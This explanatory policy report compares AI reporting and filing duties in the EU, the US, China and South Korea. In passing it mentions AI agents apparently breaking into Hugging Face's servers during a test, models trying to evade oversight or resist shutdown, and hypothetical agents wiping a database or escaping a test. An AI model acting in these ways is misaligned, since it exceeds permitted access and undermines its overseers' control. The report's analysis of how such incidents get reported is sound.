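The AI Office learns of this run 40 days before it passes the threshold. If the two-week notice period started only when the model passed the threshold, the deadline would be 20 March, nearly three weeks into training. The model is released more than seven months after the notice, and the only document the developer must send in the first part of that period is a framework that may contain little about the new model.

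Officials can ask questions while a model is being trained, and the European Commission encourages "close informal cooperation" during this period, especially with providers of systemic-risk models. How much the AI Office learns between the notice and the Model Report therefore depends largely on what it asks and how willing the developer is to answer.

### What the public can see

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. It sets no date for the first version. As of October 2026, 14 months after the duty to notify took effect, there was no sign of an official list or a count of the notices received, and neither is known to have appeared by early December.

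The European Commission has described the information it receives only in general terms. It says the AI Office has "received information" from providers of the most advanced models since August 2025 and discussed compliance with them, but it gives no numbers and names no models. The Commission also did not name the companies to which it sent formal requests about safety and security in August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

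The Commission could reasonably keep a model off a public list until release, because a notice filed before training reveals a product that competitors don't know about. That wouldn't justify leaving out models that anyone can already buy. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, which explains some gaps, but this transition period doesn't cover models first released after 2 August 2025.

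A list would also show what the Commission counts as one model. The guidelines treat everything a provider develops from the same main training run as a single model, however many products result. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, which checked for the training-data summaries that the Act requires, found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is built on Luna, OpenAI might not have to publish a second one. Outsiders can't tell whether Sol is built on Luna, or whether the two would share an entry on the Commission's list.

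### The notices as a record of training runs

With a complete set of notices, the AI Office could compare what each company planned for the European market with what it later released, and see how fast the largest training runs were growing.

They would learn much less from it about the runs themselves. The notice doesn't have to give the location of the data centre, the owner of the chips or the dates on which training will start and end. Annex XI doesn't list the location either. Article 52 doesn't require a provider to report that a run has started, stalled or failed, so a cancelled run could look much like one in progress in the files. It doesn't require an updated compute figure either, so in the example above, the Commission would still have 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP on file when the model was released, though the real total was 2.0 × 10^26.

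Similarly, because the guidelines treat a single main run as one model, a developer might spend a year on reinforcement learning and release several much more capable versions without owing a second notice. The AI Office should hear about these versions through updated Model Reports if the developer has signed the Code.

The widest gap is that a developer with no plans to sell or use a model in the EU does not have to notify the Commission, however large the training run. If its plans change after training, the Commission learns of the run only then. A model used only inside the company is generally exempt too, unless that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights.

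A company could also train a very large model, keep it in-house and use it to teach a smaller one for sale. Under the guidelines, the compute used to train the larger model doesn't count toward the smaller one's total. The company might notify the Commission of only the smaller model, or of neither. The AI Office could argue that the larger model is essential to the product, but the guidelines don't settle whether teaching another model makes it essential.

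A developer can also clearly prohibit the distribution and use of its model in the EU. If another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the guidelines treat that company as the provider. It would then have to notify the Commission of a training run that someone else carried out, perhaps months earlier, and it might be unable to find out how much compute the run used.

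## The rescinded US federal reports on training runs

The United States required reports on training runs before the EU did. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training the largest models or intended to. Owners of the largest computing clusters also had to report their clusters, even if they never trained a model. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, and the federal government has relied mostly on voluntary arrangements since then.

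### What companies had to report

An executive order instructs federal agencies, so a president needs a statute to make one bind private companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prepare American industry to supply the country's defence. It includes a power to demand information from companies.

The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave Commerce 90 days to begin requiring companies to report "on an ongoing basis". Companies had to describe the training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held each model's weights, what security measures protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers to find a model's flaws.

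The order required the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance for these tests. Until NIST did so, companies had to report any results they already had on certain dangers, such as a model helping non-state actors obtain biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, or copying itself. This requirement didn't oblige companies to run tests, so a company that had never tested for one of these dangers had nothing to report about it. Even so, the reports covered far more than the notice that developers now send the European Commission.

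The duty applied to "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from exploiting those abilities.

Like the EU AI Act, the order used compute as a proxy. Its thresholds applied until the Commerce Department wrote its own. The main threshold was 10^26 operations, and the one for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order doesn't explain the difference, but biological models tend to be much smaller than chatbots, and a fairly small one might still help somebody design a pathogen.

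### Reporting computing clusters

The order required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, a group of machines linked to work on one job, to report its existence, location and total computing power. The rule covered clusters housed in a single data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the leading training chip when Biden signed the order, has a top speed of about 10^15 operations per second in a number format commonly used for training, so a cluster would have needed roughly 100,000 of them to reach the threshold.

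The model and cluster thresholds fit together. At its theoretical maximum, a cluster exactly at the threshold would reach the main model threshold in:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

Real clusters are slower, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would do 4 × 10^19 operations per second and take about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations. It would reach the biological threshold of 10^23 in about 42 minutes.

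A developer could also pass 10^26 operations on a smaller cluster by training for longer. The 2027 training run described earlier uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP a day for 90 days, which is about 2.3 × 10^19 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, it would need a cluster with a theoretical maximum of about 5.8 × 10^19 operations per second. Under Biden's order, the developer would have had to report that model, but the cluster's owner would not have had to report the cluster.

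Cluster reports would still have helped officials check what developers told them. The owner of a cluster is often a cloud company that rents it out, so officials could have compared its report with those of the developers using it. If a cluster existed but no developer had reported a large training run, officials could have asked about that cluster. The reports would also have included each cluster's location, which the EU doesn't ask for.

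Section 4.2 also told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer that used their services to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Biden explained in a message to Congress (U.S. House of Representatives, *House Document 118-75*) that these reports rested on an existing national emergency over cyberattacks rather than on the Defense Production Act.

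### The 2024 survey and the proposed rule

Commerce gave the work to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which already surveyed defence-related industries. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. When BIS proposed a permanent reporting rule later that year in the Federal Register (2024), it described the survey but didn't disclose how many companies had answered or what they had reported. The Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing such answers unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defence.

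The proposed rule, published on 11 September 2024, would have made the reports quarterly. A US company would have had to email BIS by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or planned to conduct one in the six months after the deadline. The same schedule would have applied to acquiring a large computing cluster.

After receiving the email, BIS would have sent the company detailed questions, with 30 days to answer. If BIS found the response incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to resubmit it. The company would have had seven days to answer any follow-up questions clarifying its response, though it could have asked for more time. The questions had to cover the subjects in Biden's order, and BIS added a broad category for other information about the safety and reliability of models or about risks to national security.

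If this rule had applied to the 2027 run, which the developer books on 11 January and starts on 1 March, the notice would have been due on 15 January, ten days before the EU's deadline. But if the developer had booked the computing on 16 January, its first notice to BIS wouldn't have been due until 15 April, more than six weeks into training. Even if BIS had replied the same day, the developer could have waited until 15 May to answer, about two weeks before the main run ended. With quarterly deadlines, BIS would have learned late about runs arranged at short notice.

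The proposed rule dealt with non-reporting better than the EU's system does. Once a company had notified BIS, it would have had to report every quarter, even if only to affirm that it had nothing new. After seven such affirmations in a row, it could have stopped until it had another run or cluster to report. A developer hiding a run would therefore have had to make a false written statement, at least during those seven quarters. When a developer sends the European Commission nothing, officials can't easily tell whether it has no large run or has failed to report one.

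BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" at the time, so the rule mainly targeted models that companies had yet to build.

BIS also proposed changing the definition of a cluster by raising the minimum connection speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the condition that the machines be in a single data centre. The new definition could have covered a cluster spread across several sites with fast enough links. BIS left biological models for a separate survey.

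### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) opposed the rule's use of computing thresholds. The more fundamental objection was that Biden had used the wrong statute. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, described the Defense Production Act as a Cold War-era law for ensuring the nation's defence, but saw the order as driven by much broader concerns, including algorithmic discrimination and job losses.

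The statute's wording gives this objection some force. The Act lets the president require information "necessary or appropriate" to its enforcement or administration, including information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. A survey of how many factories can make a missile part clearly qualifies, but it is less clear that the power covers safety testing of a chatbot sold mostly to offices and students, or that a study can consist of quarterly reports with no end date.

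In the proposed rule, BIS argued that manufacturers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models to stay competitive. To make sure those models were available, it said, the government had to know who was building them. The government also had to know whether the models were reliable, since an unpredictable model in a weapon could kill people, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. The statute's definition of "national defense" supported BIS's argument because it includes homeland security and assistance to critical infrastructure.

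These replies are fairly convincing for the reports on training plans and security. Red-team results on biological weapons are harder to justify this way, because they concern how someone might misuse a model and have little to do with what industry can supply. BIS argued that the government needed the results to decide whether to invest in defences against such misuse. That connection is real, but the same reasoning would let the government demand information about almost any dangerous product. No court is known to have ruled on the question before Trump rescinded the order.

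### How the duty ended

Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he took office. The U.S. Code cites section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, which revoked a long list of orders and actions. Because Congress had never passed a law requiring these reports, he didn't need its consent to end them. A governor can't cancel California's or New York's reporting duties this way, because they are set by statute.

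Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an online tracker of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal, based on a copy collected in mid-November. No final rule followed.

BIS can still survey industry after the order's rescission because its authority comes from an older order, Executive Order 13603. It sent the January 2024 survey without any special rule, and a future administration could probably send another, provided Congress keeps renewing the Defense Production Act.

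### Voluntary arrangements since then

NIST made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements had no provision for informing the public about the testing and didn't cover some frontier developers. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation now also works voluntarily with Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

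On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands On AI Oversight* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for up to 90 days. The White House pulled that draft on 21 May, after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold back American companies competing with China. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the signed order explicitly rules out any licensing or preclearance requirement.

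The June order doesn't replace section 4.2, even for companies that cooperate. Models are covered based on their cyber capabilities, as measured by a classified benchmark, so the government must wait until a model is finished enough to test, whereas Biden's order had companies report their plans. A Congressional Research Service report also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. However, the same report mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

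On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord under which the companies would police themselves. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that did not disclose an incident would face no penalty under it.

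### Trump's order against state AI laws

While removing the federal duty, the administration also tried to limit what states could require. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, it argued that some state AI laws reach beyond the state's borders and interfere with interstate commerce. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme.

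Federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law, but this generally requires an act of Congress or a rule that Congress has authorised, not just an executive order. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has made this argument against each of the administration's moves. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal regulation already preempts state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with it. Butler's group replied that the commission has no such power.

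Colorado is the clearest example of a state weakening its AI law. Its 2024 act concerned algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement based on giving people notice. The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but they are weak evidence about reporting laws because the 2024 act was not a reporting law.

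Congress could preempt state laws, but it has repeatedly failed to agree on how. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and a later attempt to use the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years and required developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, the same deadline as California's.

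### Bills that would require reports

The June draft was 269 pages long and would have gone to as many as eight House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the draft's authors therefore split it up and put the incident reporting duties into the FRONTIER Act. Other members introduced narrower bills.

| Bill | Introduced in 2026 | What the developer would provide | When | To whom |
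|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 25 June | Reports of incidents, dangerous capabilities and some near misses | Within 7 days | Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | Reports of critical safety incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | Within 72 hours; usually every three months | Commerce Department |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Reports of incidents outside structured testing | Within 15 days | Department of Homeland Security |
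| American AI Security Act | 10 November | Access to the model, with details of its training and safety tests | Before release, for a review of 30 days or more | National Security Agency |

U.S. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). It has no compute threshold. The Commerce Department would decide which models to cover, giving particular weight to their capabilities, so the reporting duty could extend to smaller models that the state laws don't cover. Developers would have seven days to report an incident after they knew, or reasonably believed, that it had happened.

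Reportable events include the theft of model weights and a model trying to evade human oversight or resist being shut down. Developers would also have to report discovering that a model could seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, or could speed up AI research in ways that threaten security. Reports on these capabilities would restore some of what Biden's order collected through red-team results, although developers would send them only after finding a problem.

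Under an unusual near-miss provision in Moran's bill, developers would have to report a serious harm that was likely to occur if only luck or an outsider prevented it, but not if their own safeguards did. This would reduce the number of reports, but officials would learn less about which safeguards work. Other provisions would still cover some failed attempts, such as a model's unsuccessful effort to escape oversight.

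Under the bill, nobody could use a company's report as evidence against it in court, and no government could use the information to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action against it. There are exceptions for enforcing the bill itself and for preventing a risk to national security or public safety. The second exception is so broad that the protection might not reassure a cautious company lawyer. A company that withheld a report could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day. As of early July, LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) listed the bill as H.R. 9477, with Moran as its only sponsor and no action beyond referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

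The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) looks more like a national version of the state laws. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, adopts New York's 72-hour deadline, and has a public register of large developers. A developer counts as large if, over the past three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This definition would cover most of the heavily funded laboratories that California's $500 million revenue test might miss. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the federal reports.

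The register wouldn't bring back training-run notifications because, like New York's, it wouldn't require developers to disclose what they were training. The American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency details about a model's training, but only when the developer was preparing to release the model or had substantially modified it.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out another weakness in the FRONTIER Act. Members of the public and developers' employees could submit confidential incident reports, but the bill drops the June draft's whistleblower protections, so an employee could lose their job for reporting an incident.

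Representatives Ted Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face, but the bill might not have required OpenAI to report that breach. It covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and only systems offered to third parties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

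### Whether a federal law should replace the state laws

*Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, names existing California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the original FRONTIER Act's ban on state obligations, even though the ban refers to "new" obligations. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's planned rewrite would preserve stricter state laws, expand incident reporting and require disclosures about AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

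Supporters of preemption want one set of rules for companies. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argued that inconsistent state requirements are especially costly for smaller businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, opposed a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

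Schruers's argument is weaker for incident reporting than for AI regulation in general. The three state laws are already similar, and the very large companies they mainly affect can manage two different deadlines. The case for preemption would be stronger if many more states passed their own versions, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce a Utah bill that would require incident reports.

None of the federal bills had become law by early December. Any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, which improves the prospects for Trahan's version, but Trump could still veto it.

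## Filing in China and safety submissions in South Korea

Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted in November that China still has no single national AI law. Its filing duties come from separate rules that government agencies have issued since the end of 2021. South Korea put its duties into one broad law, the AI Basic Act.

### From recommendation algorithms to chatbots

The oldest of the Chinese filing duties took effect on 1 March 2022. Four agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), wrote the rules mainly for recommendation algorithms, which decide which videos, news or products a user sees. The definition in DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), also includes "generative or synthetic" algorithms, so the rules covered some generative AI before ChatGPT existed.

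Only services with the "public opinion" or "social mobilisation" qualities described earlier have to file. The provider must file within 10 working days of launch, giving its name, the type of service and algorithm, the field of use, a report assessing its own algorithm, and the text it intends to publish. If the papers are complete, the regulator must issue a filing number within 30 working days. A company that filed on the last permitted day could therefore run its service for eight weeks before receiving a number. The only ground for refusal stated in the provisions is incomplete papers, so filing is closer to a notification than a licence.

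The provider must also update the filing within 10 working days of a change and cancel it within 20 working days of closing the service. A provider that doesn't file faces a warning and an order to correct the problem. If it refuses or the case is serious, officials can suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000). They can also cancel a filing obtained with false documents.

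In January 2023 regulators extended the filing duty to "deep synthesis", their term for technology that generates or alters text, speech, images or video, such as face-swapping apps. Article 19 of the deep synthesis provisions applies the duty to technical supporters as well as service providers, according to the translation held by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. A company with no app of its own may therefore have to file if it supplies a voice-cloning model for someone else's app.

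Seven agencies then issued the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023. According to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), providers of generative services with the same public-opinion qualities must complete a security assessment and the algorithm filing. The measures set no deadline for either, so a company might argue from the wording that it could launch first and file within 10 working days, as under the 2022 provisions. In practice, the CAC runs a separate filing for generative AI and expects companies to complete it before launching a service to the public. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) calls the system a licensing regime, which fairly describes how it works.

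### One chatbot's route through the filing

A company in China that wants to offer the public a chatbot built on its own language model first assesses the service against a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) is an English translation of the standard. The "T" means that the standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but a company that ignored it would have trouble getting its filing accepted.

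The standard grew out of a 2024 technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a copy of which is in AGORA. The document covered training data safety, model safety and providers' safety measures, and service providers could use it for their own assessments. It called for companies to sample each source of training data before collecting from it, and to reject the source if more than 5% of the sample was illegal or harmful. It also called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of safety risk. Seventeen of those risks concern discrimination or content that violates "core socialist values".

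The company must also test whether the chatbot refuses the right questions. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor, the company currently needs two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the chatbot should refuse and one of legitimate questions it should answer. The company draws 300 questions from each bank. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% (285) of the first sample and no more than 5% (15) of the second. The second test prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses almost everything.

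A sample of 300 is large enough to catch a fairly weak filter. A chatbot that would refuse 92% of all such questions has only about a 3% chance of refusing at least 285 of the 300. But the result depends on the company's own questions. A company could write easy ones, or train the model on questions very similar to those in the bank, and score well without making the chatbot much safer.

The Hangzhou company then applies to the CAC's provincial office in Zhejiang. Its application normally includes the assessment report, the service agreement for users, the rules its staff followed when labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions. The provincial office reviews the documents and can try the chatbot before forwarding the application to the CAC in Beijing. If the CAC accepts the filing, it adds the service to its public list. The company must then display the model's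 name and filing number prominently in the app or on its product page.

If the company had instead built its chatbot on a model that another company had already filed, it could have registered with the local office alone. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that, by 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing and 955 applications or functions had registered locally.

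| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 446 services filed in 2025, or about 37 a month. In the first ten months of 2026, the rate was about 50 a month. According to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), the totals equal neither the number of models developed nor the number of companies in the sector.

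### Duties after launch

Once the chatbot is running, the provider has a duty somewhat like incident reporting. Under Article 14 of the 2023 measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop the chatbot from generating or transmitting it, correct the fault (for instance, by further training) and report to the authorities. If the provider discovers a user using the service for illegal activities, it must act against that user, keep the records and report that too. The article requires prompt action but gives no deadline in hours or days.

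Illegal content includes material that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads false and harmful information. A banned political answer could therefore trigger a report in China, though it would not concern a safety regulator in California. The duty also covers some events that safety regulators elsewhere would want to hear about, such as a user getting the chatbot to help with a cyberattack, and it applies even if nobody has been hurt. But if the model itself did something dangerous without producing illegal content or helping a user break the law, Article 14 would not clearly cover it.

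Officials can also inspect a service and require the provider to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithm. The penalties depend mainly on other statutes, including the Cybersecurity Law. Where those don't cover a violation, officials can warn the provider or order it to correct the problem, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the circumstances are serious. The CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures" against a foreign service that breaks the rules, which in practice means blocking it. A company probably worries more about losing access to a market with more than 700 million generative AI users than about a fine of 100,000 yuan.

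### What the filing reveals about large models

Officials learn a good deal from the filing about a chatbot's training data and its responses to forbidden questions, but much less about how the model was made. Neither the 2022 provisions nor the 2023 measures require a company to report its training compute, the start of a training run or the location of its chips. Officials could get some of this by asking, since the Chinese text of the inspection clause includes the scale of the training data. An official who also knew the number of active parameters could estimate the compute with the 6ND formula. But the clause applies only to companies already providing a service, so it gives officials no general right to question a developer that is still training its first model.

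The 2023 measures don't cover internal use, so a Chinese developer could also train a model larger than any on the public list without having to make a generative AI filing. The CAC might well know about such a model anyway, since Chinese officials have many informal ways to question a domestic company. Outsiders can't assume that the CAC knows, and the published lists wouldn't show it. The lists include each service's name, company and filing number, but not the assessment report or test results.

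Even so, China arguably collects more useful documents before release than Western governments do. California doesn't require developers to file anything before launching a model. The EU's notice can be very short, and only companies that signed the Code of Practice have committed to the fuller Model Report. The Hangzhou company has to hand over its assessment and test questions while officials can still keep the chatbot off the market. The CAC has also handled more than a thousand of these filings, so it has far more practice at reviewing models than any American state office.

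This argument is strongest for the harms the filing was designed to prevent. A state could check models for help with biological weapons by using the same procedure with different test questions and more specialised reviewers. But the existing test mainly shows whether a chatbot will say things it shouldn't. An agent could pass all 300 refusal questions and still break into another company's servers while carrying out a harmless instruction.

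The quality of the documents is also uncertain. In its introduction to another translation of the *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, CSET doubts that the government can enforce the standard's stricter parts, given the "cutthroat competition" among Chinese AI companies and their rapid model releases. With 50 new services to review each month, reviewers may have little time for each.

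### A register for exported technology

In October 2026 China introduced a reporting duty that uses a compute threshold, but it applies to exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the Ministry of Commerce published draft export controls on 16 October and required companies to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, while the controls were still in draft. The draft covers the core technology of a large model that meets any of three tests: at least 10^26 operations of training compute, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

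No released Chinese model was thought to have reached California's threshold of 10^26 operations by 20 October. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest had used about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of that figure but above the EU's threshold. The parameter test covers more, as four Chinese models had passed 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0.

The two tests give different results because training compute depends on active parameters, which are a small share of the total in many Chinese models. One of the four, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion parameters, as its name indicates, with about 95 billion active at a time. If Alibaba had trained it on 35 trillion tokens, a figure chosen here only for illustration, the calculation would be:

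6 × (9.5 × 10^10) × (3.5 × 10^13) ≈ 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP

A model of the same size that used every parameter for every token would need about 5.0 × 10^26 operations. A compute threshold alone would therefore treat two models with the same number of parameters very differently. But developers can also adjust the parameter count, and ChinaTalk expects that some might try to stay just under 2 trillion.

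Companies use the registration form to report the foreign recipient, the end user and the intended use. They don't have to announce training runs on it, and models that stay in China and weights already published are exempt from registration. The Straits Times reports that running a covered model on overseas servers would count as an export, so Beijing would learn which of the largest models were going abroad and to whom. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson gave safety reasons for the controls, including keeping AI "under human control". The form's questions suggest that the ministry is at least as interested in keeping valuable technology in Chinese hands as in safety.

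### Reporting cybersecurity incidents within hours

China requires much faster reporting of cybersecurity incidents. The CAC's Administrative Measures for Reporting National Cybersecurity Incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) points out that the main obligation to report was already in the Cybersecurity Law and two data protection statutes. The measures specify how and when to report.

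In China, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report an incident and most other operators have four, according to ABI Research's *November Deadline Approaches for Chinese Network Operators' New Cyber Incident Responsibilities* (2025). PwC's *China’s cyber reporting rule pushes limits of response readiness* (2026) adds that these deadlines apply to the more serious incidents. An annex to the measures grades incidents by scale, including how many people's data leaked and how much money was lost.

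In DLA Piper's (2025) summary of the definition, an incident is an event that harms networks, information systems, or the data and business applications in them, and negatively affects the nation, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, a human error, a natural disaster, or a software defect or failure. The definition doesn't mention AI, so whether an AI failure counts depends mostly on what it damages.

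If an AI agent wiped a hospital's appointment database, the hospital would have to report it as a software failure that harmed data, provided the damage was serious enough. If the agent broke into another company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, that company would have to report a cyberattack, again only if the damage was serious enough. It is less clear whether the agent's developer would have to report the break-in if its own systems were unharmed. The theft of a developer's model weights would probably count as harm to data.

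Other dangerous events fall outside the definition. A chatbot that taught someone to make a nerve agent would not have damaged a network, though its provider might have to report the illegal content under the 2023 measures. If engineers caught an AI agent escaping from a test before it did any harm, nobody would have to report the escape.

The cybersecurity duty covers developers with no public product, whom the generative AI rules leave out. Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问*, an official question-and-answer session, quotes the CAC as applying the measures to anyone who builds or operates a network in China or provides services through one. These developers still run networks, so if an unreleased model seriously damaged its developer's own systems, the developer would have to tell the authorities within hours, even though it had never filed the model.

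China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, describes it as a foundation for AI governance. The law's new article on AI commits the state to supporting research and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. The article gives regulators a firmer basis for future rules, but it doesn't require developers to report AI incidents. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for breaching the law's basic security duties, which include reporting incidents, to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). This maximum applies to breaches with especially grave consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions.

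China may adopt a reporting duty written for AI. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's state planning agency, promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law. According to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀* (2026), he also said that developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. He didn't specify whether to the government or to the public, and his remarks have no legal force.

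Chinese technical guidance already addresses the dangers that the filing rules leave out. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, the committee behind the national standard, warns that models are beginning to speed up their own improvement and might advance beyond human control. An appendix covers managing the risks of AI agents. The framework is only guidance, so a developer that found such a danger in an unreleased model would have no duty under it to tell the CAC.

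### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers developers of AI systems that exceed its compute threshold and meet the further conditions described earlier. These developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle, and set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must submit the results of both to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which sets the details of how companies carry out these duties and report on them.

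In the submission, a developer would describe to the ministry how it looks for dangers and what it has done about them. This is much closer to California's safety framework than to the EU's training-run notice. The ministry would also learn from the submission that a model had passed 10^26 operations, but the Act doesn't require a separate notice when training begins. Unlike the American states' rules on risk summaries, the Act also doesn't make internal use a trigger for reporting.

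A developer must have a system for noticing and handling safety incidents, and its submission should describe that system. The Act doesn't require the developer to report each incident to the ministry, and it sets no reporting deadline. If a covered model caused a serious accident, the ministry could investigate and demand documents, but it might first learn of the accident from news reports. Other Korean laws, such as those on data breaches, could still require a report for some events.

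Foreign companies with enough revenue or users in South Korea must appoint a representative there, whose tasks include submitting the safety results. This gives the ministry a local contact. Most of the models that could meet the threshold come from abroad, so the appointment may matter as much as the submission.

The maximum administrative fine is small, at 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry can fine a developer that fails to send its safety results only if the developer then disobeys an order to correct the violation. It can fine a developer for failing to appoint a representative without first issuing an order.

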